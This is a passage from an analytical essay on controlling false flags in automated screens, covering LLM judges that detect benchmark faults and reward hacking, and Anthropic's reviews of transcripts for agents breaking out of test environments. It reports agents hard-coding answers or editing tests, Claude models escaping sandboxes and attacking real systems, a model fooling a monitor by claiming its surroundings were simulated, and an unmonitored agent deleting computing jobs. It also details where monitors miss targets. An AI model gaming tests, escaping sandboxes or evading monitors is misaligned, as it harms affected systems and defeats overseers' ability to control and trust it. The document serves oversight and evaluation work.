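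The new score performs much better on high-school mathematics and about equally well on the other two AI benchmarks. For all three, the list of faulty questions comes partly from the study by Truong and colleagues, in which experts read the questions that a similar statistic had ranked as suspect. The list is therefore more likely to omit faults that such statistics overlook, and the accuracy figures may be too high.

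Ranking accuracy is also a poor guide to the number of false flags at the top of the list. With GSM8K's 88 faulty questions and 909 sound ones, an AUC of 0.873 is compatible with anywhere from zero to fifty false flags in the top fifty. There would be none if about three quarters of the faulty questions scored above every sound one and the rest were indistinguishable from sound questions. All fifty would be false if 13% of the sound questions scored above every faulty one and the remaining sound ones scored below them all. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, about 20 of the fifty would be false.

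An evaluator could add a bound to either ranking with a moderate amount of expert time. On GSM8K, experts would read about 180 randomly chosen questions, which takes 30 hours at ten minutes each, and find roughly 164 sound ones. If the evaluator then flagged every question among the other 817 or so that ranked as more suspect than all 164, the expected number of false flags would be at most five. With a 10% limit on the share of flags that are false, the evaluator could use this cut-off only if it flagged at least fifty questions.

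### Choosing between them

A reviewer with a fixed number of hours needs a limit on the number of false flags. If the evaluator can hire more reviewers, it may be better to limit the share of flags that are false, because 100 false flags may be acceptable alongside 900 correct ones.

Bounding the count is also better for finding rare misconduct. If only one transcript in 10,000 shows cheating, Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% can flag that transcript alone only if its p-value is at most 0.00001, a cutoff ten times stricter than the one for a budget of γ = 1. With that budget, the evaluator has to accept that perhaps half the flags are wrong, which is harmless if someone reads the flagged transcripts before acting.

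When flagged questions are deleted without review, there are good arguments for bounding either the number or the share of false flags. The share indicates whether most deletions were justified, but the damage to a benchmark depends on how many sound questions it loses. Losing five sound questions out of 9,900 hardly matters, even if they were half of all deletions, while a 10% share of false flags among 5,000 deletions would remove 500 sound questions.

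For a published list of suspects, the choice of limit depends on whether the flags accuse one party or several. Niu and colleagues limit the share of false flags because a list of documents may support legal or regulatory action, and they test lists drawn from 30 to 100 documents at a 10% limit. All the documents support a claim against one developer, so it makes sense to judge the list as a whole. If each flag accuses a different person, limiting the share protects individuals poorly, because the share is an average over the list. Flags just inside the cut-off are usually much more likely to be false than those at the top, and nine correct accusations don't help the tenth person, who is wrongly accused. Controlling the familywise error rate is more suitable in that case.

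An evaluator can limit both the expected number and the expected share of false flags by running the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with every threshold above γ/m lowered to γ/m. No flagged item can then have a p-value above γ/m, so the expected number of false flags is at most γ. The proof for the share still holds because the thresholds have only become stricter. In the running example with q = 10% and γ = 5, the ordinary procedure would allow about nine false flags on average, and the capped one at most five. The limit on the share determines the cut-off when targets are rare, and the limit on the number determines it when they are common.

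## Review budgets, second-stage screens and missed items

The bound on the expected number of false flags holds for any budget γ, so the evaluator has to choose γ on practical grounds. If people read every flag, the evaluator can start from how much time they have. A reviewer with 20 hours can read 120 items at ten minutes each. In the running example, as many as 100 of the flags could be targets, which leaves time for 20 false ones.

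A γ of 20 would still be too high, because γ limits only the average number of false flags. With independent errors, a screen that averages 20 false flags raises more than 20 in 44% of screenings. At γ = 13, it raises more than 20 in 2.5% of screenings, or in 14% if false flags come in groups of 20 near-copies.

Ten minutes is also optimistic for long transcripts. In September 2026, Anthropic described hacking exercises in which Claude models had broken into real systems. Those runs took between 10 and 34 hours each, and one contained about 1,880 actions. When lengths vary this much, the evaluator can budget reading time directly. If every item has level a, the expected time wasted on false flags is at most a times the time it would take to read the whole collection. For example, reading 9,000 transcripts at ten minutes each and 1,000 at two hours each would take 3,500 hours. A reviewer willing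 to waste seven hours on average can therefore use a level of 0.002, which corresponds to γ = 20.

For comparison, Anthropic's monitoring of internal traffic sends about 50 transcripts a week to human reviewers, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Even if every one were a false flag, reading them at ten minutes each would take about eight hours a week.

Automated screens can flag more items than staff can handle. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated checks on training environments, the tasks on which a model practises. By spring 2026, faulty environments were turning up faster than staff could fix or remove them. Human reviewers also missed faults by dismissing some correct flags as false positives, which kept faulty environments in use for longer. Anthropic doesn't blame workload for those mistakes.

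If a flag triggers an action automatically, γ should depend on how much is lost when the flag is false. After the break-ins, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks an agent's attempt to escape its test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. A false flag 15 hours into a run wastes 15 hours of computing, so an evaluator willing to lose 30 hours per batch can accept two. A safeguard in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, denies a single action, tells the agent why and lets it continue, asking the user only after three denials in a row. If a wrong denial wastes a minute, the same evaluator could accept 1,800 per batch.

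### What a strict budget costs

A smaller budget requires a higher cut-off, which misses more targets. Suppose the scores of clean items and targets are normally distributed with the same spread, but targets score higher on average. For 10,000 items and γ = 1, the cut-off is 3.72 standard deviations above the clean average. If targets average two standard deviations above clean items, a target must score 1.72 standard deviations above the target average to be flagged, and 4% do. The table shows the share of targets caught at other budgets.

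| Average gap between targets and clean items | γ = 1 | γ = 10 | γ = 100 | γ = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 4% | 14% | 37% | 64% |
| 3 standard deviations | 24% | 46% | 75% | 91% |
| 4 standard deviations | 61% | 82% | 95% | 99% |

With 100 targets, these percentages are also the numbers of targets caught. At a gap of three standard deviations, raising γ from 10 to 100 adds 90 false flags and 29 targets, or about three false flags per extra target. Raising it from 100 to 500 adds 400 false flags and 16 targets, or about 25 per extra target. At ten minutes an item, finding each of those last 16 targets takes more than four hours of reading. That is a lot of time to spend on finding a misprinted answer key, but very little for finding an agent that attacked a real company.

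The evaluator should lower the cut-off until the items just above it are no longer worth reading. If finding one more target is worth two hours, or 12 readings, the right cut-off is where one in 12 of the items just above it is a target. In this example, that gives a γ of about 128 and catches 78 targets.

Evaluators rarely know the gap or the number of targets in advance. They can estimate the gap by running the screen on known targets, or set a generous budget and read the flags from the highest score down. The bound still holds if they stop early.

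### How often language-model judges are wrong

A budget of 5 on 10,000 items allows one false flag per 2,000 clean items. Published error rates for language-model judges are much higher.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave coding agents programming problems together with the test files, so an agent could cheat by hard-coding answers or editing the tests. GPT-5 then judged each solution from only the problem statement and the final code. Of the 308 solutions, 12 were real cases of cheating, and GPT-5 falsely flagged three of the other 296. That is about 10 false flags per 1,000 clean solutions, though with so few errors the true figure could be anywhere from 2 to 29.

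Two of the three false flags were on the 18 solutions to ambiguous problems, where the tests reject some correct answers or break the problem's own rules. The third was among the other 290 solutions. A benchmark with many faulty tasks would probably produce more false flags for cheating.

Gabor and colleagues compare their figure with one from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR measured a false-positive rate of 4.6%, or 46 per 1,000, when looking for cheating by GPT-5. Gabor and colleagues suggest that METR's tasks were more complex, or that its judge did not separate out heuristic solutions, which pass many tests without solving the general problem. In EvilGenie, GPT-5 marked 4.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs as strict cheating, or 25.3% if heuristic solutions are included. If the evaluator considers heuristics clean but the judge flags them, they alone could add about 200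 false flags per 1,000 runs.

Some researchers fix the false-positive rate in advance. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) had a judge score responses from 0 to 10 and chose the cut-off that gave a 5% false-positive rate on validation data, or 50 false flags per 1,000 clean responses. They took the validation data from the same kind of task as the responses being screened because they found the judge hard to calibrate otherwise, so the 5% rate may not carry over to other tasks.

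The most detailed figures come from *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, which used GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to look for four kinds of flaw: ground truth access (the agent can reach the answer without doing the task), unclear answer formats, tasks that an agent can pass by guessing, and broken tools. People graded between 79 and 333 transcripts for each flaw.

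| Flaw | False flags per 1,000 clean transcripts, GPT-5.4 | The same, Sonnet 4.6 | Targets caught, GPT-5.4 | Targets caught, Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth access | 160 | 50 | 70% | 42% |
| Unclear answer format | 30 | 110 | 25% | 45% |
| Guessing | 140 | 60 | 93% | 44% |
| Broken tools | 110 | 80 | 74% | 17% |

Many of the false flags arose because the judges lacked context about the benchmarks. They flagged ground truth access on almost every transcript from CVE-Bench, where looking for hidden information is part of the task. They also flagged missing software packages in CORE-Bench as a fault, although installing them is part of that test. Explaining each benchmark to the judges might remove whole groups of false flags.

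The true rates may also be higher than the table shows, because the human graders could see the judges' output, which may have nudged them towards agreeing with it. Anthropic similarly warns about its own analysis of the break-ins, which relied heavily on language-model graders. It trusts comparisons between conditions more than the absolute rate from any one grader, because a badly calibrated grader tends to distort both conditions in a similar way.

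### Adding a second stage

An evaluator whose judge makes 50 false flags per 1,000 clean items can pass everything it flags to a second screen, and show people only what both flag. The expected number of false flags is then

E[V] = m₀ × f₁ × f₂

where f₁ is the first screen's false-positive rate and f₂ is the second screen's rate among clean items that the first has already flagged. In the running example, a first screen with a 5% rate flags 495 of the 9,900 clean items. If the second screen wrongly flags 5% of those, about 25 reach a person.

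f₂ is the second screen's false-flag rate on clean items that the first screen flagged, which is usually higher than its rate on all clean items. A clean item that triggered the first screen, such as an honest repair of a broken test, is likely to trigger the second as well. If two screens each have a 5% false-flag rate and wrongly flag exactly the same items, f₂ is 100% and all 495 false flags remain after the second screen.

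The transcript study reports how often each of its two judges flags a clean transcript and how often at least one does. Adding the two separate rates and subtracting the combined rate gives an estimate of how often both judges flag the same clean transcript. For guessing, this is 14% + 6% − 17% = 3%. The same calculation gives the share of targets that both judges catch.

| Flaw | Clean transcripts that both flag, per 1,000 | Expected if errors were unrelated | Targets that both catch |
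|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth access | 10 | 8 | 37% |
| Unclear answer format | 10 | 3 | 9% |
| Guessing | 30 | 8 | 44% |
| Broken tools | 20 | 9 | 13% |

For guessing, both judges raise a false flag on the same transcript nearly four times as often as they would if their errors were independent. The other differences are inconclusive. The published rates are rounded to whole percentages, so each figure for false flags shared by both judges could be off by up to 15 per 1,000. Even the result for guessing is based on only 79 graded transcripts.

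Requiring two screens to agree also means missing many targets. GPT-5.4 alone catches 74% of the broken tools, but only 13% are caught when Sonnet 4.6 must also flag them. A second screen therefore needs a high catch rate of its own and should preferably use different information from the first.

The first stage is often a cheap test that saves calls to an expensive judge. Gabor and colleagues propose using hidden tests this way, sending the judge only the solutions that pass the visible tests but fail the hidden ones. This would miss some cheats. Of the three solutions that Claude hard-coded for unambiguous problems, at least two failed the visible tests too, so they would never have reached the judge.

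To measure f₂ directly, the evaluator runs the second screen on clean items that the first has flagged. If the first screen flags 5% of clean items, the evaluator needs about 20,000 clean items to get 1,000 flagged ones. A simpler option is to treat the two screens as one, give the lowest possible score to any item the first does not flag, and calibrate the combined score on clean items. The measured rate then includes the effect of any overlap between the two screens' errors.

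### Anthropic's reviews of its transcripts

In 2026, Anthropic used two stages to search its past evaluations for break-ins, and the first was smaller. After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped a test environment, Anthropic looked through 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents involving six runs. The review began on 23 July, and Anthropic had identified all three incidents by the next day. Reading every run at ten minutes each would have taken about 23,500 hours, so software must have ruled out nearly all of them.

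That review missed an incident for a reason unrelated to the cut-off. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for runs that might have had internet access, and the agent missed a set of them. Staff noticed the gap in August while assembling transcripts for METR. When they scanned the missing runs, they found a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. In a second scan, Claude reviewed these and found the four known incidents and nothing else as serious. Anthropic already knew about all four before this scan, although The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* presents the scan as the way it found them.

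The number of transcripts that went on to human readers does not seem to be public. It depends almost entirely on the second scan's false-positive rate:

| Second-stage false-positive rate | Expected false flags from 9.2 million | Reading time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6% (METR's judge) | 423,000 | 70,500 hours |
| 1% (GPT-5 in EvilGenie) | 92,000 | 15,300 hours |
| 0.1% | 9,200 | 1,500 hours |
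| 1 in 920,000 | 10 | under 2 hours |

To send people at most ten false flags on average, the second scan needs a false-flag rate of about 1 in 920,000. Certifying that rate with 95% confidence under the Neyman-Pearson rule requires running the scan on at least 2.76 million clean transcripts without a single false flag. These must all be transcripts that the first scan passed on to it, and confirming by hand that they are clean would take about 460,000 hours.

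Testing the second scan on random transcripts would be misleading. Suppose Claude wrongly flags one in a million clean transcripts, and every transcript it wrongly flags contains a web address that also triggers the first scan. Multiplying the two overall rates predicts 481 million × 0.019 × 0.000001, or about nine false flags. The true number is 481, because the first scan removes none of these transcripts.

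Very low flag rates may be achievable. For eleven months, Anthropic accidentally ran about 133 million exchanges from its human-feedback contractors without classifiers that block dangerous biology. As ai.rud.is recounts, it later had a model review the transcripts it had kept. Apart from deliberate safety tests, the model flagged 62, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. If the kept transcripts covered at least half of the exchanges, the model flagged fewer than one transcript per million exchanges. This rate doesn't show whether the model was precise or just rarely flags anything.

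An evaluator reviewing old transcripts can do without a certified false-flag rate, because they can count the flags before anyone starts reading. If the second scan flags 92,000 transcripts, the evaluator can raise the cut-off, provided the scores are fine-grained enough to rank the transcripts. With a live monitor, every false flag interrupts a run or a reviewer as it happens, so the evaluator needs to know the rate beforehand.

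### Estimating what the screen missed

The bound covers only clean items, so it doesn't limit how many targets the screen misses, and those may be among the most serious. A screen can miss a target when the model gives a plausible excuse for its behaviour. Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors on the run in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor accepted this. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

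Screens also miss items that are never passed to them. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic monitors some internal traffic completely and some at rates as low as 0.02%, and the hacking incidents that led it to raise its risk rating all occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%. If that sampling is by action, and the monitor would flag 1% of the 1,880 actions in a run, the chance that the sample includes any of those 19 actions is only 4%. If the monitor would flag 50%, the chance is 85%. In another case, an employee's unlogged agent started other agents outside the monitoring, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic learned of it from the deletion.

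For items that went through the screen, the evaluator can estimate the misses by reading a random sample of those it left unflagged. If n of the U unflagged items are read and x are targets, the estimated number missed is U × x/n. Suppose the running example has γ = 5 and a gap of three standard deviations. The screen then flags about 39 targets and 5 clean items, leaving 61 targets among 9,956 unflagged items. A sample of 300 takes 50 hours to read and will typically contain about two targets. Finding two gives an estimate of 66 missed targets, with a 95% confidence interval of 8 to 238, so the screen's catch rate could be anywhere from 14% to 83%.

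Reading more of the items just below the cut-off gives a better estimate, because most missed targets are there. In this example, about 52 of the 61 missed targets are among the 500 items scoring just below the cut-off. The evaluator could read 150 of those 500 and 150 of the remaining 9,456. Each target found in the first group counts as 500/150, or about 3.3, missed targets, and each one found in the second counts as about 63. The standard error falls from about 44 to 26 for the same amount of reading. Most of the remaining error comes from the second group, because each target found there has such a large weight.

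*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* weights its sample in the same way. The target was for people to read 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark, and each transcript was weighted by the number it represented. The catch rates are still uncertain. GPT-5.4's estimated catch rate for broken tools is 74%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 42% to 100%. A useful estimate needs about 100 confirmed targets. If one transcript in ten is a target, finding that many by random sampling means reading about 1,000 transcripts.

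Reviewers will also miss some flaws in the sample. If they noticed every one, finding none in 59 transcripts would be enough to rule out a flaw rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence. The study assumes that people notice 80% of flaws, which raises the number of transcripts needed to about 75. For a judge that notices half, it is about 120.

Random sampling is impractical for events as rare as Anthropic's break-ins. Anthropic's first scan set aside about 472 million transcripts. If people read 3,000 of these at random and found no incident, up to 470,000 of the transcripts could still contain one. To be 95% confident that fewer than ten did, they would have to read about 122 million.

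For such rare events, evaluators have to test the screen on known or planted targets instead. Anthropic's large scan found all four known incidents, but that result is compatible with a catch rate as low as 47%. Even that bound assumes the four were a random draw from all incidents, which they were not, since Anthropic already knew about them when it ran the scan. Planted cases can provide a larger sample, and the transcript study created some by deliberately breaking tasks while developing its judges. However, a catch rate measured on planted cases applies only to the kinds of target that evaluators thought to plant. Evaluators can also attack the screen directly. A METR staff member did this to Anthropic's monitoring for three weeks and found several new weaknesses.
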